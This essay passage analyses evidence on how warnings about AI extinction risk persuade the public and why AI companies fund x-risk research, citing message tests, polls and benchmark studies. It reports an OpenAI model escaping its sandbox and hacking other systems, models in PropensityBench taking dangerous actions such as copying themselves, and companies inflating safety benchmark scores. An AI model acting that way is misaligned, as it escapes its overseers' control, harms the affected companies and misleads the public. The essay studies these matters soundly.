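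Less common reasons were that people would keep AI under control (9%), that AI has benefits (9%), that it isn't capable of such harm (5%) and that the fear comes from science fiction (3%). The small number who mentioned science fiction counts against the idea that most opponents find x-risk ridiculous.

An argument that AI could kill everyone answers only some of these people's objections. It might change the mind of the respondent who did not see why a dangerous computer "cannot just be shut off". Among Field's experts, 35% likewise agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. But the argument would do little to change the mind of someone who accepts the danger and thinks climate change is more urgent. Some of the resistance also came from the statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent's whole objection was "It's not nuclear war bad", and someone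 could think that and still want a good deal done about AI.

Of all the objections, events are most likely to weaken the one that AI is not a threat yet. One respondent in 2023 wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". By summer 2026, campaigners had an incident to describe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups, recommends telling people about an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others. The share of people who say "not yet" has probably fallen since 2023, but Rethink Priorities has not published a repeat of the exercise.

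### How long the effect lasts, and how much it amounts to

All these studies measured opinions immediately, so it is unknown whether anyone was still more worried a week later. Georgiadis did not look into this, and Field lists it as a limitation of his study. A company that wants lasting goodwill, or a campaign that wants votes, would care more about people's later opinions.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that some of the change could last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction remained two months later. *Durable attitude change using active processing* reports a similar experiment on legal kidney markets and free trade. Most changes survived for a week. After seven weeks, only arguments told as stories still had an effect, although a change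 remained at eighteen weeks when the researchers combined all types of argument. People who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference.

If that holds for x-risk, the effect of a story about how people lose control of AI would last longer than the effect of a list of reasons. In Wilson's pilot, a story about gradual loss of control also had the largest immediate effect of the four texts, though the differences between them could easily be due to chance. But both longer experiments used conversations, in which people could raise their own doubts and get an answer. Readers of a headline can't do that, so I expect its effect to fade faster.

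The effect of a warning also depends on what people hear next. People who read one will sooner or later meet someone who disagrees with it, and in AI Impacts' survey a few unanswered objections turned a small rise into a fall. The audience at Harvard heard objections too, but Soares was there to answer them, and estimates still rose. The two audiences were so different that the comparison proves little, but it does suggest that results from one-sided texts overstate what a warning achieves once other people can reply to it.

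The evidence so far suggests that the arguments persuade people a little on average, and some people much more than others. Most participants in the AI Impacts survey and at Harvard did not change their views at all. The large changes were among people who knew little about the subject and had chosen to listen to an hour of it. The news coverage of September 2026 may have left fewer such people, and no published experiment has tested the arguments on the public since. The premise that x-risk does little to move general audiences therefore looks right for headlines and short arguments. It may well be wrong for long conversations, which few members of the public will ever have.

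## Do warnings about jobs, children and misuse persuade more people?

Even if arguments about extinction change few minds, arguments about other dangers might change fewer. The January 2025 comment was based on the opposite assumption, that other safety work wins over the public more easily. Several organisations have since compared warnings about extinction with warnings about jobs, children and other familiar subjects. Most wanted to know what campaigners should talk about first, so they looked at what makes people act rather than what makes them think well of a company.

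### The Seismic message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about the dangers of AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling.

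Survey researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give most of them high marks, and few have the patience to rank 18. Picking the most and least compelling of four is easy and forces a choice. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they saw it. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people all see the same four messages.

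| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.4 |

Each person adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores always add up to zero. A negative score means that people preferred the other messages. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise take a score of zero to mean that people picked a message as best and worst about equally often. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in their test, so chance should have had little effect on the order of the themes.

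Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. The three messages about children performed most consistently, which suggests that the subject is persuasive however it is worded.

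Warnings about more immediate harms didn't always score higher. Inequality and mental health are problems people already have, yet both scored lower than weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that fears about global security raised the score for weapons that month. Weapons are also easy to picture, which may be what the successful themes have in common.

The ranking varied somewhat between groups. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. Women responded to the children messages more than men did. Messages about inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34, and those about weapons mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when they write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics". It came last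 or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, all based on research about other subjects. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to warnings about AI.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, so they dismiss the reminder and hold more tightly to what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues infer from studies of cancer care and advertising that a message as blunt as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then put them off. But a message about weapons of mass destruction should also remind people that they could die, and that theme ranked third.

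The second is that people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, even if they are well educated and know about this bias. A forecast in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster will then feel unrealistic. This might explain why readers dismiss a long scenario like *AI 2027*, which describes such a rapid takeoff. It explains much less about a comparison of one-line messages, which give readers little chance to extrapolate growth.

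The third explanation, a lack of personal reference, fits the results best. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But self-interest can't fully explain the results, because participants without children ranked the messages about children second. In March 2026, 79% of Americans were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer job opportunities, while only 56% were concerned that it would cost them or a relative a job within a year, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). The research group Clearer Thinking also found that people worry more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. Warnings seem to work best when people can imagine the harm happening to somebody.

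Trippenbach and colleagues come close to saying this in a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy. Nuclear war could also end civilisation, so by their reasoning the film should have failed to persuade people. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, a frightening incident could make the same warnings about AI much more persuasive.

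Another explanation is that people think extinction is bad but improbable. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people wanted society to spend far more on preventing human extinction from any cause. Yet the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. Someone with those views could prefer a message about jobs because losing a job is more likely, not because they are suppressing thoughts of death.

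### How far to trust the ranking

MaxDiff can't show that a message fails. Participants have to pick a worst message whether they find all four moving or all four silly, and their choices would look the same in the data. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test supports only the claim that it is less effective than five other themes. The test also didn't measure anyone's opinions before and after reading, so its results can't be compared with those of the persuasion experiments.

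Nobody had to sign or write anything, either. People are often wrong about what would motivate them, as a large trial on climate change suggests. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in Britain. People said beforehand that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. In the trial, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better.

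Trippenbach and colleagues do have some evidence about behaviour, from Google searches between 2021 and 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far above those for "AI extinction" after news reports that chatbot users had killed themselves. The largest rise came in August 2025, when the news covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, rose at the same time. Searches don't measure support, and one tragedy dominates the data, but the pattern agrees with the results of the message test.

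Three messages per theme is also very few. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, the other two averaged zero. A single bad message could have done the same to existential risk. Wording can matter a lot even when the subject stays the same. In June 2026, support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

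The test also left out privacy, which may be the public's largest complaint about AI. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported a Fox News poll from April 2026 in which 63% of voters said AI mostly hurts privacy and 56% said it mostly hurts job creation.

The Seismic Foundation also had a stake in the outcome, since it advocates the strategy that the test supports. Many of the sources in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* carry retrieval dates from September 2025, so the argument for talking about everyday harms was probably in place before the fieldwork in October. Predicting a result is good, but researchers who expect a theme to lose may unintentionally write weaker messages for it. The result also describes the public of October 2025, eleven months before the September 2026 warnings.

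### Other comparisons

A trial in Britain addresses some of these weaknesses. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results as index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The lab had registered its plan in advance, and the random assignment makes it much easier to attribute differences between the groups to the texts.

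The winner's score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the other results against it, in which case a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* doesn't report how many of them had read about extinction, which is the figure a campaigner would most want. The Social Change Lab also conceded in its funding application, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may not work outside it.

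Still, extinction came last in both countries under two different methods, so one clumsy sentence is unlikely to explain the result. The evidence about which theme comes first is weaker. Jobs came first in the American test, but that test didn't include the environment, which came first in Britain, well ahead of jobs. Seismic's focus groups may explain why jobs did worse there. Participants cared about jobs but tended to think it was up to them to retrain, which gave them no obvious reason to write to their representatives.

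The Social Change Lab's analysis found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. It also found that people acted more when a harm was happening now and when it affected others they felt responsible for. Two American tests from early 2026 also point to anger. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, the statements with the highest net agreement attacked AI as a threat to workers and a tool of a rich elite. Blue Rose Research tested more than a thousand political videos and found that attacks on the companies and billionaires who profit from AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Agreement with a slogan and support for a party are both poor measures of concern about AI, so neither result shows that people would ignore extinction. The results do show that campaigners can easily reach people through a familiar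 grievance.

The most encouraging result for people who want to talk about x-risk comes from focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. It persuaded liberals fairly well and conservatives hardly at all. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risk had seemed like conjecture in the first round but now seemed real.

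This is what we would expect from the footnote about *The Day After*, but focus groups are weak evidence. They are small, Engagious published no scores, and it also changed other parts of the script. In the second version, it acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Both scripts also began with current problems, so the groups can't show how well the escape story would have worked on its own.

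### Misuse and autonomous AI

In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are much more worried about people misusing AI.

The question doesn't cleanly separate x-risk research from other safety work, because both options mention harm to humanity, and a person who used AI to design a pandemic could in principle kill everyone. Like MaxDiff, the question also forces a choice, so someone terrified of both dangers is counted under only one. A third of Americans picked the autonomous machine, which is a large share for an idea that was supposed to be "weird and unrelatable". Without an earlier poll that used the same question, we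 can't tell how much of that third was due to the news that month.

People's tendency to worry more about misuse could be useful to a company. The public readily understands why a company would stop customers from using a chatbot for fraud or bomb-making. The wrongdoer in those cases is also someone outside the company, whereas an autonomous AI that turns on people is the company's own product.

The rest of the evidence is harder to apply to companies. The January 2025 comment was about goodwill, but a warning that gets people to sign a petition may do so by making them angry with AI companies. In Seismic's five-country survey of June 2025, 42% said that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said that they do. A company won't become popular by reminding people that its product might take their jobs, and its safety team can't promise that it won't. But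 a company can act to protect children and then tell the public about it. The strong results for children are therefore the best support for the premise that other safety work impresses the public more. That support is indirect, because nobody seems to have shown people a company's work on child safety and its work on alignment and asked which made them think better of the company.

### Do the two kinds of warning compete?

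Some critics think that talk of extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from problems that AI already causes. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If these critics were right, a company or campaigner who emphasised x-risk would be doing so at the expense of children and workers, and would deserve less goodwill.

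Hoes and Gilardi designed their 2024 experiments to test this distraction argument, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants also rated AI's immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If talk of x-risk distracts people from these harms, participants who had just read headlines about extinction should have rated them lower than the control group did.

The extinction headlines mostly didn't reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. Only the second experiment produced a result in the critics' favour. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point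 scale, but this fall narrowly missed significance after correction. It also didn't recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than an existential catastrophe.

So reading about extinction probably doesn't make people care less about bias or unemployment, at least in the few minutes afterwards. But participants rated each danger separately and could give them all high marks, whereas a minister with one slot for a bill, or a foundation with one grant left, has to choose. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

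In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) set out that institutional version of the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate about future systems. The second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms.

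Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment, and it could also have caused the worry about extinction. Executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction. Politicians kept addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, because a law against present harms may also reduce future ones. They cite steady or growing search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it.

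The paper concedes that attention to x-risk could cause some distraction. Someone worried about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing. A limited budget for regulation won't satisfy both. The concession seems right, and it makes the dispute about how much distraction x-risk causes. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, so a critic may suspect that the paper favors its own side. Its examples are also mostly from 2023 and 2024.

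Events since then have mostly supported them. In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed both a law on companion chatbots and the first American law aimed at the catastrophic risks of frontier models. One session is a small sample, but legislators distracted by extinction would probably not have passed the chatbot law.

### Which message should campaigners lead with?

If the two kinds of warning don't compete for people's concern, campaigners can use both, but they still have to decide which comes first. The case for starting with jobs or children is that a campaign needs members before it can win anything. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with a town in Pennsylvania, where more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre and stopped it. Over 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose such projects.

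Trippenbach and colleagues hope that victories of this kind will lead to wider protections. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could produce laws that require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Those rules could then be applied to dangers that most voters never think about. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, because separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. Britain's Online Safety Act is another. It owes much to the case of Molly Russell, a girl whose death a coroner blamed partly on online content, and the government later extended the law to AI chatbots.

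The case for leading with x-risk starts with the gaps in such laws. An age limit on companion chatbots does nothing about a model that a company uses only on its own computers, where an escape might begin. A data centre that one town turns away can be built in another. Blue Rose Research's example script on jobs promises guaranteed work, health care and housing to people whom AI replaces, but a government could provide all three and still leave companies free to build systems that nobody can control.

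Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at parental controls and content warnings, which might make things worse by satisfying the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls the overlap between such laws and frontier safety its least proven claim. The Social Change Lab also has reservations, despite the results of its trial. Writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), it observed that activists had persuaded cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but that these victories remained local and didn't address the larger risks. California's chatbot law likewise didn't grow into a frontier law, and legislators had to pass a separate bill that was about catastrophic risk from the start.

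Some campaigners still lead with extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to warn their followers about rogue AI. Such campaigners can cite Wilson's pilot, in which 80% of readers said they supported federal regulation more after spending about three minutes on a text about catastrophic risk. But the pilot had no control group, so it is weak evidence against two tests in which extinction came last.

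A third option is to connect current harms to existential risk. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that the climate movement linked warming to traffic pollution, which people could smell. Engagious recommends a similar approach for AI, starting with current problems and moving to the escaped model, then catastrophe, then specific laws. In its first round, participants supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Those policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, all of which bear on x-risk. A campaign might therefore be able to open with harms to children and still ask for a law that covers extinction risk.

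That would meet the strongest objection to leading with everyday harms, provided that the clauses on extinction survive. It is easy to agree to a kill switch in a focus group, but when companies lobby to remove it from a bill, somebody has to care enough to object. Parents who joined the campaign to protect their children may be content as long as the clauses protecting children remain.

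## What does an AI company gain from x-risk research that cheaper safety work does not give?

The message tests suggest that a company could please more of the public by protecting children than by studying how to control future AI systems. But the tests did not measure what each kind of work costs, and they covered only the public. The January 2025 comment was about goodwill per unit of spending, and the reply was about recruits, so comparing the two would require cost figures and evidence about recruits.

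### A formula for goodwill

Let v be what one point of an audience's favour is worth to the company, and p the number of points that a project gains with that audience. Then, adding one term for each audience:

goodwill for money spent = (v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …) ÷ cost

A one-point gain in reputation might mean that one more person in every hundred thinks well of the company. A one-point gain among recruits involves far fewer people than one among the public, but each recruit may matter much more to the company.

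Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child-safety feature costs $2 million and gains a company 3 points of favour with the public, while an x-risk team costs $20 million and gains 1 point with the public and 20 with prospective recruits. If a point of public favour is worth 1 and a point of recruits' favour is worth r, the feature gains 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 per million dollars and the team gains (1 + 20r) ÷ 20. The two are equal when 1 + 20r = 30, or r = 1.45, and the team is the better buy when r is higher. If recruits' favour were worth nothing, the feature would be thirty times better value than the team, which is roughly what the first commenter had in mind.

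The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the invented example | The team is the better buy once r exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.45 |
| Public concern about AI raises the team's public gain to 10 points | 1.00 |
| The research frightens people, and the team loses 10 points with the public | 2.00 |
| The child-safety feature also gains 1 point with recruits | 2.90 |
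| Better products pay back $15 million of the team's cost | 0.33 |

The September 2026 polls make a larger gain with the public more plausible, but also a loss, because frightened people may blame the company.

The result depends most on what recruits think of the cheaper work. If the child-safety feature gained 2 points with recruits, the x-risk team could never match it per dollar, no matter how much the company valued recruits' opinions, because each project would gain one point with recruits per million dollars and the feature would still do better with the public. The reply therefore works only if recruits are valuable and care much more about x-risk research than about other safety work.

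The formula undervalues the team relative to child-safety features because it assumes a company can buy the same feature ten times. If each new feature gains half as many points as the one before, ten of them cost $20 million and gain about 6 points. The team is worth more than that if r exceeds 0.25. So a rich company that has already done the cheap, popular safety work would have reason to fund x-risk research even if it valued recruits only modestly.

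Appealing to recruits could easily be worth that much. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial price. That average stake is twice the cost of the invented team. Much of that money came from growth in the company's value, so it isn't what Anthropic paid to hire anyone, but it shows how much money can depend on a few thousand people.

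### What the companies publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit according to each institution's share of the authors.

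Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. The companies paid less attention to bias, and Strauss and colleagues concluded that only academics now study it. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in everyday use, such as medical advice, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Papers on those topics made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but more than six times as many that mentioned misinformation. No paper from either group dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

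Companies publish a lot of alignment research and little on the harms that ordinary people recognise, which seems to conflict with the January 2025 comment's view that alignment research is a poor way to win goodwill. One explanation is that the number of papers is a bad measure of spending. Companies protect children mostly by writing filters and employing moderators, which seldom leads to a paper, and the keyword search had no category for child safety. The alignment category also includes the routine training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, much of which has little to do with extinction.

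Universities have no chatbot to defend, yet at 6% they hardly studied these harms more than the companies did. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the general neglect to access, since the companies keep the records of how people use their products. That is a reason to want more openness from companies, but it also makes the difference in published topics weaker evidence of corporate motives than it seems.

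### Why companies study alignment

The simplest explanation for why AI companies fund alignment research is that it makes their products better, since a model that ignores its user's intentions is hard to sell. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped bring both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to prominence. If this were the whole explanation, companies would readily fund research that improves this year's model but be reluctant to fund research on systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI's record is consistent with this. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, which was to work on controlling AI much more capable than people, but according to The Next Web, it dissolved the team in May 2024.

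Another explanation is that founders and staff believe the risk is real. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's dangers by 2016, five years before he co-founded the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. The team therefore can't have begun as a way to please customers, although investors and recruits were already paying attention.

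A company that believes in existential risk should make some decisions that cost it money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's record by saying it had held back its model Mythos for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. But belief explains Anthropic's papers better than those from Microsoft or Meta, which are in the same count. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, the view that the danger comes from the model itself rather than from how a company sells it.

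Publicity is the remaining explanation, and lawsuits make it more plausible. A company that published evidence of its chatbot making teenagers dependent would help the lawyers suing it, whereas a paper about how a future model might deceive its makers describes no harm to actual people. X-risk research can therefore let a company look candid about danger without admitting that it has hurt anybody, unlike research on its current products. Strauss and colleagues make the first half of this argument, that companies have economic and reputational reasons to underplay the harms of products already in use.

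That advantage has shrunk since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the sandbox escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A company that studies loss of control may now be studying an accident that its own systems caused.

The desire to improve products probably explains most of the alignment papers, because it applies to all five companies and requires no assumptions about anyone's sincerity. It explains much less of the work on problems that current products don't have. Someone has to want that work for its own sake or for its effect on the company's reputation.

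When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, his farewell message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as "an informal promotional entity" for the company (TechBriefly, 2026). His case fits the January 2025 comment rather well, since the commenter thought researchers on AI's economic benefits should worry about this more than alignment researchers should.

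### Safety scores that rise on their own

The hypothetical team cost $20 million because real x-risk research needs skilled people and a lot of computing power. A company that only wants to appear to be making progress on safety may be able to do so for almost nothing.

Companies often report safety as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, checked whether such scores measure anything separate from general ability. They rescaled the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation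 between models, so it works reasonably well as a measure of overall ability.

Finally, they ranked the models by ability and by each safety score, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A higher safety score always means a safer model. A result of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Agreement with ability |
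|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks people write to get round its rules | −31.4% |
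| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's own opinions back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. A company could train a larger model for commercial reasons, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce progress on safety at no extra cost beyond the announcement. Ren and colleagues list public relations as one way safetywashing arises, and expect more of it when the public or regulators put pressure on a company.

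The tests that track ability include those for alignment and for supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors, but not the main bias tests. A company that is satisfied with a score can therefore imitate some x-risk work for less money than it can imitate work on bias. This weakens the January 2025 comment's assumption that x-risk work is an expensive way to look good.

A model that repeats fewer falsehoods has still improved in that respect, even if its score correlates highly with capability and nobody set out to make it honest. The result also doesn't discredit research on supervision. QuALITY gives researchers hard material for testing whether people can oversee a better-informed machine, and the machine's own score doesn't measure that. Some of the correlations were also negative. More capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons, so a company that did nothing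 about safety would look worse on those tests every year.

Later studies found weaker links between safety scores and ability. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves, the correlation between general quality and safety was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most likely to take dangerous actions. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower. On tests like these, a company has to do some safety work to get a better score.

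An AI company may be able to choose which safety test to report. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents and found three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score for not carrying out harmful tasks. On another benchmark, where models judge records of what AI agents did, it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. A small model may do well at avoiding harmful tasks partly because it is bad at completing tasks in general.

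The scoring can also mislead. The main measure in that record-judging test is F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's "unsafe" verdicts are right) with recall (how many of the unsafe records it catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 tested models scored. Wang and colleagues also found that F1 correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model recognised correlated at only 0.16. So whether a benchmark appears to measure safety or ability can depend on which score is used.

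An ordinary customer won't notice any of this. A machine-learning engineer might, but only by reading past the headline score.

### Does x-risk research attract recruits?

The most direct testimony comes from Amodei, who has an interest in the answer. He wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, and that many had joined because they knew the company for "some responsible or positive practice". Fore reports that he asks such recruits to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. At a conference in 2024, he said that a rival that hears the same reason five times gets sick of it and soon has "a team that's doing the same thing".

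If the rival ends up with a team, at least some of these practices must have been teams, which gives some support to the view that research attracts people. But Amodei gave no figures, and a "responsible practice" could just as easily be a policy on weapons or privacy as a study of alignment. His account suggests that many engineers care how their employer behaves. It doesn't show that they care more about x-risk research than about other safety work, and that difference matters a lot in the invented example.

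Amodei's story also implies that the benefit doesn't last. Once a rival has set up its own team, the first company no longer stands out and must fund the research just to keep up. Amodei would count this as a success, since *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". But a company that cared only about recruitment would have reason to expect less from x-risk research than it gained at first.

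Anthropic's early history is better evidence because it doesn't rely on anyone's recollection of their motives. Nolan reports that most of the first employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Work on x-risk was presumably a large part of what attracted them. They helped start a company that investors valued at more than a trillion dollars within six years, so a small group of people who care about x-risk can be worth a great deal to an employer.

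People's reasons for joining now are less clear. In 2026 Anthropic hired Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, along with two of Jumper's former Google colleagues. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that at least six chief technology officers of billion-dollar start-ups have joined since late 2024. These are the kind of people the January 2025 reply described, since their skills would help any company build better models. They may have come for the mission, for the colleagues, or because Anthropic was winning.

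新智元 also reports that Amodei warned his staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission. The report is second-hand, but the warning is awkward for a chief executive to give, so it is more believable than his praise of the company's appeal. With the average stake above $40 million, he is very likely right. As pay rises, a good reputation adds less, and it becomes harder for outsiders to tell whether pay or reputation brought someone in.

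People also don't always stay on the side of the company that attracted them. Lilian Weng led safety at OpenAI until November 2024, then co-founded a start-up. 新智元 reports that she returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to lead research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Job seekers worried about extinction could also have ended up in commercial roles. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, once listed jobs in IT support, general software engineering and product development at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. It removed one of the listings after a critic complained.

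Even jobs with "safety" in the description cover different kinds of work. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was advertising for analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, moved to Anthropic. One person's move proves little, but it suggests that some staff value other safety work too. If there are many like her, a company could attract recruits with work that the public also appreciates, and the case for x-risk research as a recruiting expense would be much weaker.

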